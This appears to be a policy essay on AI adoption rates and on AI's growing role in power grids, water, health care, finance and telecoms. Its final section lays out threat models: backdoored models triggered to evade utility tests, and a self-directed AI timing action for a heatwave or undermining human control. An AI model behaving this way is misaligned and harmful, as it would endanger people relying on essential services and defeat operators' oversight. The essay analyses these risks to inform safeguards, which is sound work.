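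The evidence on infrastructure also has gaps. All 50 predictive systems make predictions about people. Simple formulas may have remained in use there partly because complex ones are not much better at predicting human behaviour, but they may be much better at forecasting demand on a power grid. Narayanan and Kapoor also exclude military AI from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and its own pressures, so their prediction of slow diffusion does not cover defence, where competitive pressure is probably greatest.

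### Why adoption figures range from 18% to 86%

Estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The share has since grown, from 20.6% in the two weeks to mid-June to 25.0% in the two weeks to 1 November, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, which tabulates the Bureau's releases.

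*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of executives in four countries conducted with central banks, found that 69% of firms use AI. A Goldman Sachs survey of US small businesses found that 86% do (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (St. Louis Fed, 2026) gives figures based on company spending, and *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), which compares surveys, gives figures for individual workers.

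| Source | Sample | What counts as use | Date | Share using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau survey, from Kent Applied | US businesses with employees; 200,000 receive each round | Any business function in the past two weeks | Two weeks to 1 November 2026 | 25.0% |
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia | Any current use from a list of AI technologies | November 2025 to January 2026 | 69% (US: 78%) |
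| St. Louis Fed | US businesses in the records of Ramp, a corporate-card company | Any payment for an AI product or service | September 2026 | More than half |
| Allen | Individuals in the US | Generative AI for work | November 2025 | About 41% |
| The Tribune | 2,473 alumni of a Goldman Sachs course for small businesses | Any use by the business | 10–24 August 2026 | 86% |

The wording of survey questions explains much of the difference between estimates of AI use. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked businesses whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then asked about use in any business function, so a builder who used a chatbot to write emails could now answer yes. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) shows that among firms with at least 250 employees, about 12% said yes in September 2025 and about 30% did in February 2026. Some of that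 increase was probably real growth in AI use, but most of it must be due to the new question.

The old question misled people about the trend as well as the level. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated in November 2025 that the employment-weighted share had fallen one percentage point to 11%, and described a sharp fall at the largest firms. That series can't be extended because the wording changed, but the broader question showed a steady rise from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, with firms of every size contributing.

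The Bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, after an executive order, and began asking about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that "do not know" answers rose from 9.6% to 13.9% in the first round with the new term, though nobody has established that the term caused the rise. The earlier figure may matter more here, because a business cannot reliably exclude AI it doesn't know it has, and nearly one in ten could not say whether they used AI even when the question was in familiar words.

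Yotzov and colleagues instead gave executives a list that included text generation, image creation, data processing with machine learning, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counted a firm as using AI if it used any of them. By this measure, 78% of US firms used AI in November 2025, when the Census figure was about 17%. A list reminds people of uses they might forget when answering yes or no, and the question was not limited to the past two weeks. The list also mixes general-purpose AI with much narrower systems. Only 41% of firms in the four countries used language models to generate text, which is a better guide than the overall 69% to the spread of the systems that worry people most.

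Counting firms also gives different results from counting workers, because a three-person café and a bank with 50,000 staff each count as one firm. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but 32% when weighted by employment. About a third of employees therefore worked at a firm that used AI somewhere, though they didn't necessarily use it themselves. Yet about 41% of individuals in Allen's comparison said they used generative AI for work. Some of that difference is probably shadow AI, which the manager who fills in the Census form may not know about.

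The other two figures depend heavily on who is in the sample. The Ramp index covers only businesses in Ramp's records, so it could be too high for American business in general. It could also be too low for the firms it covers, because it misses free tools and AI built into other software. Goldman Sachs surveyed owners who had chosen to take a business course and to answer the survey, and they are probably keener than most on new tools. The trend among them is more informative than the level. The share using AI rose from 56% in 2024 to 77% in 2025 and 86% in 2026.

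### How much work AI does

Most measures of how heavily people use AI are much lower. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed personally used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. More than a quarter did not use it at all, and only 7% used it for more than five hours. American employees averaged 1.8 hours, or 4.5% of a 40-hour week, which is above the range that Narayanan and Kapoor cited for August 2024 but still small. Around nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the past three years, much as one would expect from the history of electrification.

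The Goldman Sachs results show the same gap among businesses that are enthusiastic about AI. Of these businesses, 86% used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their core operations. According to The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026), 63% of the owners who used AI did so every day, but just 18% used agents, and 73% paid nothing or less than $100 a month. Most of these businesses could probably give up AI with some inconvenience. About three quarters of the users also had no formal policy on how employees may use AI, and without one a business can come to depend on it without deciding to.

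The hours people spend using AI are becoming a poor measure of how much work it does, because a worker may spend five minutes giving an agent a job that then runs for three hours. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the hours worked by interactive AI agents at the company outnumbered employees' hours by 6 to 1. Anthropic builds the agents and is a very unusual employer, but its experience shows how heavily a single organisation can use them.

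In the latest edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic rated how much Claude decides for itself on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for longer and more independent work, averaged 0.37 points higher than chats and sessions in Cowork, another of its products. About two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more of the work on the same kind of task. To produce a blog post, for example, the median user of chat or Cowork went through 13 rounds of discussion, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt.

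Part of the gap remained when Anthropic compared sessions that used the same model. Claude Code sessions on its Sonnet models still scored 0.26 points higher. The product therefore seems to affect how much people delegate to AI, separately from the model's ability. An organisation could give AI considerably more authority by moving staff from a chat window to an agent, without buying a more capable model.

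Businesses that connect Claude to their own software delegate even more. The September 2025 edition of Anthropic's report found that 77% of business uses through the company's programming interface (API) followed an automation pattern, in which people hand over a task with little further involvement. The share was about 50% in its chat service. The January 2026 edition found that automation still dominated API traffic.

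Use is also fairly concentrated by task, though less than before. The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19% of traffic on the chat service in February 2026, down from 24% three months earlier. Coding was still the largest use, at 35%. In the latest edition, which sorts chat and Cowork conversations by what they produce, explanations made up 17%, documents and reports 15%, and guidance 11%.

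These figures don't measure what share of the economy's work AI does. The 77% is a share of what businesses send to Claude, so a company that automated only one trivial task would raise it. The Index cannot count people who use other companies' models or no AI at all. Its API figures cover only traffic sent directly to Anthropic and leave out customers who reach Claude through another firm's cloud service. The conversations also don't show whether anyone acted on the result, such as whether an engineer followed a maintenance plan or discarded it.

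The survey that accompanies the latest Index has a similar problem. Its roughly 9,700 respondents are regular Claude users. About 30% have computing jobs, compared with 4% of American workers, and people in transport and construction are under-represented. More than a third of respondents expect AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year, but programmers' expectations about their own jobs are weak evidence of how much of a pipefitter's work AI will be able to do.

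### The case for faster diffusion

Critics of the slow-diffusion view argue that software can spread faster than electric motors did. Factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild their factories, whereas a software company can add AI to a product that millions of people already use. The Goldman Sachs survey supports this argument. In the survey, 86% of business owners used AI, and 54% of those users had it through existing software, such as accounting programs and office suites. That is about 46% of all the businesses in the sample.

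Narayanan and Kapoor anticipate this point and reply that people don't start using a new feature as soon as it is available, because they have to learn what it is good for and change how they work. This is a good answer about productivity but a less reassuring one about safety, because an AI feature may have access to a company's email and files even if employees haven't changed how they work. Availability alone is enough to expose a company to some risks, but the company becomes dependent on AI only if people actually use it.

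Agents may also lower the cost of integration. An agent can work with a company's existing software and write the code that connects one system to another, which used to require a team of programmers. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, August 2026) reports a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling up agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. Nearly a third of all respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI.

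But the share of smaller organisations scaling up agents stayed at 22%. If agents had made integration cheap for everyone, that share should have risen too. Large companies have technical staff to supervise agents and enough repeated work to justify the effort, so the cost seems to have fallen mainly for companies that could already afford it. That group may well include large infrastructure operators, but probably not a small town's waterworks.

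Wilmers and colleagues found that human attention had become the bottleneck even at Anthropic. Non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff were building tools to monitor the agents' work instead. Narayanan and Kapoor would count this as a limit on the speed of adoption, but it is a weak one because an organisation can always get past it by reading less. Output then grows while supervision declines, which is worse for safety than slow adoption.

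The rapid growth of AI's capabilities since 2025 is another reason to doubt the essay. It described AI's effect on real software engineering as apparently modest, which is hard to say of the leading AI companies now. Wilmers and colleagues report that Anthropic produced more code per person as agents spread through the company, and that individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools. If unreliability was holding AI back, better models should partly remove that obstacle.

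So far, adoption across the economy has not jumped, even though models have improved enormously. The share of American firms using AI grew by 7.3 percentage points in the eleven months to October 2026. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach half of all firms around the end of 2029. Firms have also become good at predicting their own use. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), about 9% planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and actual use matched that by the end of June. TechInformed describes research by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis that found a similar match. In late 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. If AI were spreading very rapidly, these predictions would probably have been less accurate.

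Depth of use is growing faster than breadth, though from a low base. Yotzov and colleagues found that senior British executives' own use of AI rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week in less than a year. If it grew by half every year, it would reach ten hours a week in about five years. Extrapolating from two points is risky, and executives may be unusual, but that would be much sooner than the decades Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

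Their theory also explains little about what happens after a business has integrated AI. A company that has rearranged its procedures around one model can often switch to the next by changing a setting. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* studied business customers between April and November 2026, when the company released three new families of models. Weekly requests to its frontier models per active user grew 3.5 times, while all requests per user grew only 1.4 times. People who already used AI at work moved to the stronger models within months.

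These are one company's customers, and their requests don't show how much authority the model had. Across 19 kinds of department, models' improvement on a test of professional tasks also correlated only loosely (0.34) with growth in frontier-model use. Still, slow adoption offers much less protection if only the first adoption is slow. A business might take ten years to build its planning around AI and then, in an afternoon, replace the safer models it had come to trust with a dangerous new one.

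### Whether high-stakes sectors lag

Sectors with the most dangerous work don't generally have low AI adoption, which suggests that safety doesn't slow all use of AI. In the Census survey for the two weeks to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms, according to Kent Applied. In finance and insurance, the rate was 33.9% in early May, when the U.S. Census Bureau put the national rate at 19.8%. Within health care, nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

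The figures show that AI has entered dangerous or heavily regulated industries at least as quickly as the rest of the economy. It probably did so through office work in most cases. This does not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, whose prediction is about high-stakes tasks, because the Census survey counts a clinic that drafts appointment letters with a chatbot as a user, just like one that lets AI choose drug doses.

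The Census Bureau has started to ask which functions firms use AI for, and its latest supplement divides them into 15 categories. Its examples include marketing, human resources and customer service, which are very different from operating a dosing pump or a circuit breaker. A national survey could therefore show AI use doubling without showing whether any of the growth was in control rooms.

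## Where AI now sits inside power, water and other essential services

Nearly all large American electricity companies use some AI, though mostly outside the control room. In April 2026 Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned utilities. All of the utilities were piloting or deploying "traditional" AI, which is mostly narrow machine learning, according to T&D World's *Deloitte: Utilities Increasing AI, Geospatial Investments to Strengthen Grid Resilience*. The share was 68% for generative AI and 38%, or about 23 companies, for agents. Equipment inspection, condition monitoring, early fault detection and outage management were the most mature uses.

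"Piloting or deploying" can mean anything from a two-month trial in one office to a system that hundreds of engineers rely on. The survey also left out city-owned utilities and rural cooperatives, many of which are small. How deeply AI has entered an essential service depends on what the AI is connected to and who can overrule it. The table sorts current uses by how close they come to the equipment.

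| Function | What goes in | What comes out | Who approves | Kind of AI | Furthest stage with public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Weather, past demand, live readings | Expected demand, wind and solar output, battery charge | Operators decide how to use the forecast | Narrow | Routine operation |
| Planning studies | Grid models, engineering standards, connection requests | Prepared data, simulation runs, draft reports | Engineers | Agents directing conventional simulators | Early use |
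| Inspection and maintenance | Drone images, video, sensor readings | Suspected faults, ranked repairs | Maintenance staff | Mostly narrow | Routine operation |
| Alarm triage | Alarms and network data | Ranked alarms, explanations | Control-room operator | Language models and agents | Test versions, new products |
| Advice to operators | Live plant or grid conditions | Suggested actions | Control-room operator | Mixed | Prototypes, new products |
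| Changes to control logic | Plain-language requests, performance data | Controller code, suggested settings | Engineer | Mixed | Early use, mainly in factories |
| Direct control | Sensor readings | Commands to equipment | Nobody approves each command | Narrow | Routine operation at some sites |

### Forecasts and planning studies

Forecasting is the most established use of AI on the power grid. ERCOT manages about 90% of Texas's electricity load, and its *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes typical examples. One tool predicts how much energy the state's grid batteries hold, and another predicts the demand of large flexible users such as cryptocurrency mines. Both update every hour, forecasting two hours ahead in five-minute steps, and a day and a week ahead in hourly steps. The tools average the predictions of seven machine-learning models, and a neural network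 adds a separate forecast for some extreme weather.

These models are narrow and cannot give orders, but they still influence what happens on the grid. CSIS's *AI for the Grid* explains that predicting a spike in demand hours or days ahead lets operators schedule reserves and avoid stress that could trigger rolling blackouts. If a forecast misses the spike, the grid may be short of reserves even though a qualified person approved the schedule.

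ERCOT was also developing a tool to catch bad data before it distorts electricity prices. The existing checks follow fixed rules, and some errors could go unnoticed for more than six months. The new tool is meant to find mistakes that people and simpler software have missed.

In its 2025 review, ERCOT discussed language models only as a possibility. Potential uses included searching maintenance records and, much more ambitiously, recommending which customers to disconnect during an emergency. ERCOT thought the models' probabilistic nature limited their reliability in critical applications. Security standards for the grid also restrict ERCOT's use of cloud computing, where most frontier models run.

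General-purpose AI tools have got further in grid planning, which is more removed from live equipment. Before a power station or data centre can connect to the grid, engineers study how it would affect the network. Amazon Web Services (AWS) now sells agents that do parts of these studies. T&D World reports that Duke Energy's engineers helped develop the agents and are using them. An agent prepares the data and runs the utility's existing simulation software, which does the physical calculations. Engineers direct the study and make the final decisions.

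AWS, which sells the agents, says they cut data preparation at Duke from about two weeks to hours. The demand for such help is real. At the end of 2025, more than 2,000 gigawatts of generation and storage were waiting to connect to American grids, and the projects that started operating that year had spent a median of more than five years in the connection process.

Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory are trying "grid foundation models", which learn from voltages, power and frequency instead of text. Hendrik Hamann, the project's chief AI scientist, said such models can finish connection studies in minutes, up to a thousand times faster than before, according to the trade magazine POWER. The models can handle a range of grid tasks, but they can't write an email or hack a computer. If they work well, utilities could get much of the benefit of AI in planning without using a general-purpose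 model.

Planners usually have years to find an error in a grid plan before anything is built. They may still miss it, and operators would then inherit a grid that is weaker than its designers believed.

### In the control room

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the reliability standards for the continent's main grids, published a white paper on AI in real-time grid operations in November 2024. The paper, which is non-binding guidance, treats AI mainly as support for human operators, who make the decisions. That description still fits the public evidence two years later, although the tools have since moved considerably closer to the controls.

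The same month, the National Renewable Energy Laboratory published an early design for eGridGPT, a language-model system for transmission control rooms (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024, *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*). The United States has about 140 of these control rooms, counting backups, and they process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. The researchers explore linking eGridGPT to a digital twin, a simulated copy of the grid, and call for rigorous testing and human oversight. eGridGPT is a research project, so it provides little evidence of what operators use at work.

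In a March 2026 presentation, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a research organisation for the electricity industry, demonstrated aLLarMa, a tool that answers plain-English questions about grid alarms (EPRI, 2026). An operator might ask for all the voltage alarms at a substation and get a diagram, a table and a written explanation. Anyone can try the early online version, which covers a single substation.

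EPRI says that aLLarMa keeps operational data separate from the language model and that its design eliminates hallucinations, the false statements such models sometimes make. The separation should make invented alarms much less likely, but "eliminates" seems too strong, because a model can still misread the question or explain a correct table badly. A utility can run the tool on its own server with no internet connection, or in a private cloud with access to frontier models. Both installations are called aLLarMa, but they are very different for anyone who wants to keep frontier models out of control rooms.

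The tool began by helping operators find alarms, and the 2026 version added basic suggestions about what to do.

Siemens Energy is working on AI that would give more consequential advice, recommending which parts of a grid to switch on or off to relieve congestion. The project is one of 278 that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026. The AI would generate safe switching options and rank them by risk, technical limits and the operator's preferences. POWER describes the first phase as an open-source prototype that the team will test against conventional methods, with an operator reviewing each recommendation. Nearly all of the 278 projects are at this first stage.

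Commercial products may reach plant operators sooner. In July 2026, Emerson announced five AI agents for power and water plants, due to launch in the autumn (*New Ovation AI Agents enable operators to resolve complex issues*, 2026). The agents run inside Ovation, the company's control platform, so operators see their recommendations on the screens they use to run the plant.

One agent ranks and summarises alarms when hundreds arrive together. Another tracks start-up sequences. If a steam turbine stalls while starting, it looks for the condition blocking the next step and recommends a fix. The remaining three predict equipment failures, trace the causes of faults and look for control loops that perform badly.

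Emerson says that in one early deployment an agent found a failed start-up condition in seconds, where a person would have needed hours, and that another agent caught an equipment problem early at a major utility. Two successes chosen by the seller are weak evidence of reliability, but they suggest that at least some plants have already tried the agents on real equipment. Emerson also says the agents take action "with human approval", which implies that an agent can carry out at least some steps itself once an operator agrees.

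### Control logic and direct control

Emerson's loop-monitoring agent comes close to altering a plant's control logic. It recommends changes to badly tuned controllers, and engineers review them.

EPRI is experimenting with a more autonomous assistant, Raphson, which creates a group of agents to carry out grid studies. One agent specialises in protection relays, the devices that disconnect a line when they detect a fault. It can simulate short circuits, check whether relays will act in the right order, update their settings and record which solutions failed. Raphson works with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and with models that run on a utility's own computers.

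The agent works on models of the grid, so presumably somebody still has to install the new settings in real relays. But small changes to relay settings can have large effects. A relay that is too sensitive can cut off a healthy line, and one that is not sensitive enough can leave a damaged line live.

Factories have gone further. Siemens sells an Industrial Copilot that turns an engineer's plain-language request into code for programmable logic controllers, which the engineer checks before loading. The German manufacturer thyssenkrupp announced in 2024 that it would use the assistant widely, starting with machines that test batteries for electric cars. Waterworks and power stations use the same kinds of controller, but there is very little public evidence on how much of their code AI now writes.

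AI was controlling equipment directly before any of these language-model tools existed. In 2018 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind let a system run the cooling in several of Google's data centres. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, used neural networks to predict how different actions would affect energy use, and sent instructions for the best actions to the data centre. The local control system checked each instruction against safety limits before carrying it out, and human operators could take over at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30%.

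In a second case, an AI from the automation company Yokogawa ran part of a distillation process at a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days in early 2022. Previously, people had to adjust the valves by hand. The plant's owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in 2023.

Both systems are narrow, and neither runs a public power grid or waterworks, though some official lists count chemicals and data centres as critical infrastructure. Still, they show that some operators will let AI control physical equipment.

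### What regulators know

New York has made one of the first attempts in the United States to find out how its utilities use AI. On 17 September, the state's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry and ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days, with the first lists due by 16 November. Utilities must also disclose their AI policies, which the commission will compare with common standards. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports the decision, though "audits" is a misleading word for it. *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (WXXI News, 2026) adds that utilities will then report twice a year.

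The September order therefore began an examination and made no findings about whether any particular system was safe. It did explain why the regulators were worried. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection that includes Walton's story, quotes their concerns about hallucinations, configuration errors, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness", meaning that a system may fail when conditions change. One official called possible AI failures a new category of risk for the commission. Nobody has yet measured the "growing dependency" that the headline warns about.

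Most of the examples on record are modest, and none of the following involves an AI operating a circuit breaker. Con Edison, which serves New York City, uses AI for customer service, inspections and mapping. The New York Power Authority has analysed drone data to manage trees and other plants near its lines. National Grid has used a system called GridCARE to free up capacity for large new customers.

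The lists could reveal more, but the important uses could be hard to find among the rest. The order defines an AI system as one that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, so a ten-year-old demand-forecasting model counts as well as a new agent. A utility might report 80 uses, of which only two matter much for safety. The commission will also look at the type of AI, which should help, but it would learn most from a column showing what each system can do without approval.

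Even less is known about AI use by Connecticut's utilities. In October the state's attorney general, William Tong, and its consumer counsel petitioned the utility regulator for a similar review. According to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026), Tong's office knows that utilities use AI, but the extent isn't public. Keller (2026), in *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*, reports that the petition cites statements by Avangrid and Eversource about adopting AI tools. The petition asks about customer systems, meters, power-plant maintenance and outside vendors. Outside researchers can't be expected to have good numbers if the attorney general has to rely on company statements.

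The utilities may not have good records either. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand*, quotes an expert who said that most utilities "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". This is one person's judgement, not a survey finding, but it fits Wilden's broader report that uneven and unauditable outputs are holding back wider use.

Requiring a human to approve everything would be a weaker safeguard if records were poor. Suppose a relay setting turns out to be wrong eight months after an agent suggested it. Investigators would want to know which data the agent used and what the engineer saw before approving the setting. Without that record, they couldn't tell a bad recommendation from a careless approval or find other settings with the same flaw.

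### Water, health care, finance and telecommunications

There is less public evidence of AI use in water than in electricity. In one documented case, DC Water, the utility for Washington, DC, has used a system called Pipe Sleuth to examine video from inside its sewers. A narrow image-recognition model marks possible cracks and other defects, and staff decide what to repair. A mistake could leave a damaged pipe unrepaired, but the model is not connected to any pump or valve.

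Emerson's new agents are meant for water plants too, which would bring AI much closer to treatment and pumping. It is unclear how many plants will use them or already have something similar. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small, and no national register of the AI they use. New York's lists will cover only the utilities under the commission's order, and many American water systems belong to towns and cities.

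Health care offers much better evidence of general-purpose AI in daily work. The Permanente Medical Group, a large group of doctors in California, introduced AI scribes in 2023. A scribe listens to an appointment and drafts the medical notes, which the doctor checks and signs. In a little over a year, more than 7,000 doctors used the scribes in over 2.5 million appointments.

An AI scribe doesn't choose treatments, so it has almost no formal authority, but its notes become part of the record that the next doctor reads. If it leaves out an allergy and a tired doctor signs the note, the omission can affect treatment months later. When Epic's sepsis alerts failed, by contrast, doctors received a warning that they could compare with the patient in front of them.

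Narrow AI has had real authority in finance for years. Card networks such as Visa score each payment for signs of fraud in a fraction of a second, and the customer's bank uses the score to help decide whether to accept the payment. No employee approves each payment, because none could work that fast. Such automation is tolerable in large part because the harm from one error is small and usually reversible. The same error in millions of payments at once would be much more serious.

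In 2024 the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority asked British financial firms how much of the decision-making in each use of AI was automated. They found that 55% of uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Foundation models, which include large language models, accounted for 17% of uses, and a third of all uses came from outside suppliers. These figures are now two years old and predate most of the current agents. No comparable survey exists for American power or water companies, though this one would be easy to copy.

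Telephone companies use both kinds of AI. By 2025 Verizon had given 28,000 customer service staff an assistant based on Google's Gemini models, which suggests answers during calls. Vodafone and Ericsson have used narrower AI on the network itself. In a London trial, software switched radio equipment to a sleep mode when it predicted little traffic, and the companies reported that this cut the daily power use of 5G radios by up to 33%. A wrong answer from the Gemini assistant might cost a customer money, while a badly timed sleep command could weaken coverage for people who need to call an ambulance. Operators publish far more about energy savings than about failures.

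### How general-purpose AI gets in indirectly

Suppliers are the most obvious way for a frontier model to reach an operator that never chose to buy one. Emerson designed its agents to fit into the Ovation 4.0 platform, and a plant that already runs Ovation can add them one at a time without changing its control system. The customer still has to choose each agent, which is better than having it switched on by default. But the choice may look like a routine software purchase, and buyers may never ask which model the agent uses. Emerson has 28 more agents planned, as well as a tool that lets customers build their own.

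Software that AI has helped to write is harder to spot. One of EPRI's prototypes is an assistant that uses ChatGPT to write scripts for simulating fast electrical disturbances. An engineer might use the results to decide how much stress a piece of equipment must withstand. By the time a crew installs the equipment, the utility may have no record that a language model wrote part of the analysis. Testing the script helps only if the tester knows what the right answer should look like, and specialists in such studies are hard to find.

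Cloud services create a different dependence. AWS manages the agents that Duke Energy's planners use, so the utility relies on AWS to keep them running and decide when they change. The grid's security standards limit this dependence for the most sensitive systems, as ERCOT's difficulty with cloud computing shows, but they offer less protection in planning offices.

Shadow AI bypasses purchasing. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries, Microsoft and LinkedIn found that 75% of office and other knowledge workers used AI at work, and that 78% of those users brought their own tools. So about 58% of knowledge workers brought their own AI tools to work. Some probably had permission, which makes this an upper estimate of shadow AI. A 2025 survey by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, covering more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, asked more directly about rule-breaking. Almost half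 of the employees who used AI admitted to using it in ways that broke their organisation's rules.

Neither survey gives a figure for utilities, let alone for control rooms. Many control-room computers have no general internet access, which must reduce the problem there, but operators can easily get around that with a phone. An operator who photographs an alarm screen and asks a chatbot what it means is using a frontier model in the control room, and New York's inventory would miss this because the utility does not know about it.

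### Advice and control

So far, the AI that directly controls physical equipment is mostly narrow, while general-purpose AI is mostly used for advice. This gives some support to the claim that powerful AI can be kept out. Judging by the public evidence, a rule barring general-purpose models from sending commands to equipment would require few operators to remove anything, and it would not affect the use of AI for forecasting.

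An AI system that starts as an adviser can end up in control, because following its advice can be tiring. Google's data-centre cooling system began in 2016 by making recommendations, which staff carried out. They found that this took too much effort and supervision, so the company gave the system direct control, and it worked well. A utility with a good record of AI advice and too few operators would be tempted to do the same. That might well be right for a narrow system that engineers can test thoroughly, but the utility would have much less reason for confidence in a frontier model.

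Approval became a formality for the tired grid engineer in Thapa and colleagues' scenario, and the same can happen on an ordinary shift. As an invented example, suppose an operator receives 40 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and needs 15 minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all would take ten hours, leaving two for everything else, so the operator will start to approve the familiar ones quickly. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, 66% of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and most of them were not dealing with many alarms at once.

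Operators can check some of an AI agent's advice quickly. If an agent reports that a turbine won't start because a particular valve is shut, the operator can look at the valve. Diagnosing the fault may take hours, but confirming it takes a minute, so the agent saves time without weakening supervision. Confirming the root cause of a complicated failure, however, may mean repeating most of the investigation. In such cases, much of the time an agent saves comes from not checking its work for mistakes.

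A further problem with alarm triage is that operators cannot review alarms they don't see. If 300 alarms arrive and an agent puts ten at the top of the screen, the operator can judge whether those ten deserve attention but may not look at the other 290 until the emergency is over. An agent that wrongly ranks a cooling failure at number 150 has influenced the plant as surely as one that sends a bad command, even though it only gave advice and the operator approved every action.

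## How one faulty or hostile system could cause wide damage

An agent that wrongly ranks a cooling failure at number 150 endangers one plant. Wide damage requires the same failure in many plants at about the same time, or trouble that spreads from one plant to others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats the first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover as separate steps, and warns that evidence for one does not automatically support the others. There is much more evidence about how AI systems fail than about how their failures would spread through infrastructure.

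### Error, takeover and a system's own aims

The damage could start with a mistake by the AI, an attacker who takes control of it, or an AI that pursues its own aims. An engineer might see the same wrong relay setting in all three cases, but embedding AI in infrastructure adds a different danger to each.

A mistake an AI makes in a single chat usually harms only the person who reads it. An embedded system repeats its mistakes wherever it does the same job, and other software and people build on the results before anyone notices. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) describes a language model that mistakes threatened lawsuits for ones already filed. If several insurers use that model, the error can enter all their calculations at once. Even a change to the model can be disruptive, because it may prompt several insurers to revise their reserves at the same time. But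 when the provider of a shared model fixes a defect, every customer who installs the new version benefits.

An attacker who takes over an AI system embedded in a utility gains its passwords, its data connections and the trust of the staff, whereas an isolated chatbot would provide very little. The attack can also begin long before the utility buys the system. Thapa and colleagues describe backdoors, which an attacker creates by adding malicious examples to a model's training data. The model then misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger, so it can pass the utility's tests if they don't include that trigger.

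Attackers have used shared software in a similar way without AI. According to GAO's *Cyber Resiliency* (2024), a report by the US Congress's audit office, they broke into several federal networks in 2019 through SolarWinds Orion, a program that many agencies used to manage their networks. The agencies had installed the program themselves, for good reasons. (Outsiders can also attack with AI systems of their own, but that danger exists whether or not utilities use AI.)

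The third possibility is what most people call loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines this as advanced AI operating outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". The definition includes both systems actively undermining controls and people passively giving control away. Embedding AI in infrastructure can cause the passive kind even if the AI behaves perfectly. For example, a grid company that cannot schedule its power stations without an AI has already lost some of its control over that AI.

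If the AI did have aims of its own, being embedded in infrastructure would give it access to equipment and make its operators reluctant to switch it off. Ordinary errors come at more or less random times, but a strategically aware system (or a human attacker) could wait for a heatwave, when the grid has little spare capacity. Copies of one model would probably have similar aims, so they might act alike without communicating. There is no public evidence of an AI doing this inside a utility.

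How a utility can fix the problem also depends on the cause. It can often deal with an error by returning to the previous version of the model, and with an attacker by cancelling passwords and restoring a clean copy. Neither would be reliable if the model's aims came from the way its developer trains all its models, because the restored model might have the same aims.

### Twenty utilities and one model

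As a baseline for understanding common-mode failure, suppose that 20 utilities each have a 1% chance of a serious AI failure in any year, and that the failures are independent. The chance that ten or more fail in the same year is then about 2 in 10¹⁵, or about once in 600 trillion years. Nearly all of that comes from cases where exactly ten fail. There are 184,756 possible groups of ten, and the chance that a particular group fails while the other ten utilities keep working is 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99¹⁰.

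Now suppose all 20 utilities use one model, which has the same 1% chance of failing but fails everywhere at once. The chance that ten or more utilities fail is then 1% a year, or once in a hundred years. The expected number of failures is 0.2 a year (20 × 0.01) in both cases.

The shared model would also look safer for a long time. With independent systems, at least one utility has a failure in about 18% of years, and the chance of a decade without any failure is 13%. With the shared model, the chance of a decade without a failure is 90%. A regulator who compared the two by counting incidents would therefore probably prefer the more dangerous one. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) uses a mathematical model to reach a similar conclusion about banks, that the worst scenario involves the shared provider even though most recorded incidents happen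 elsewhere.

Splitting the utilities between suppliers changes the odds that many fail at once, but not the expected number of utility failures, which is 0.2 a year in every row of the table. The table assumes that each supplier's model has a 1% yearly chance of failing for all its customers, and that suppliers' models fail independently.

| Arrangement | No failures in a year | Ten or more utilities fail | All 20 fail |
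|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent systems | 82% | 2 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10⁴⁰ |
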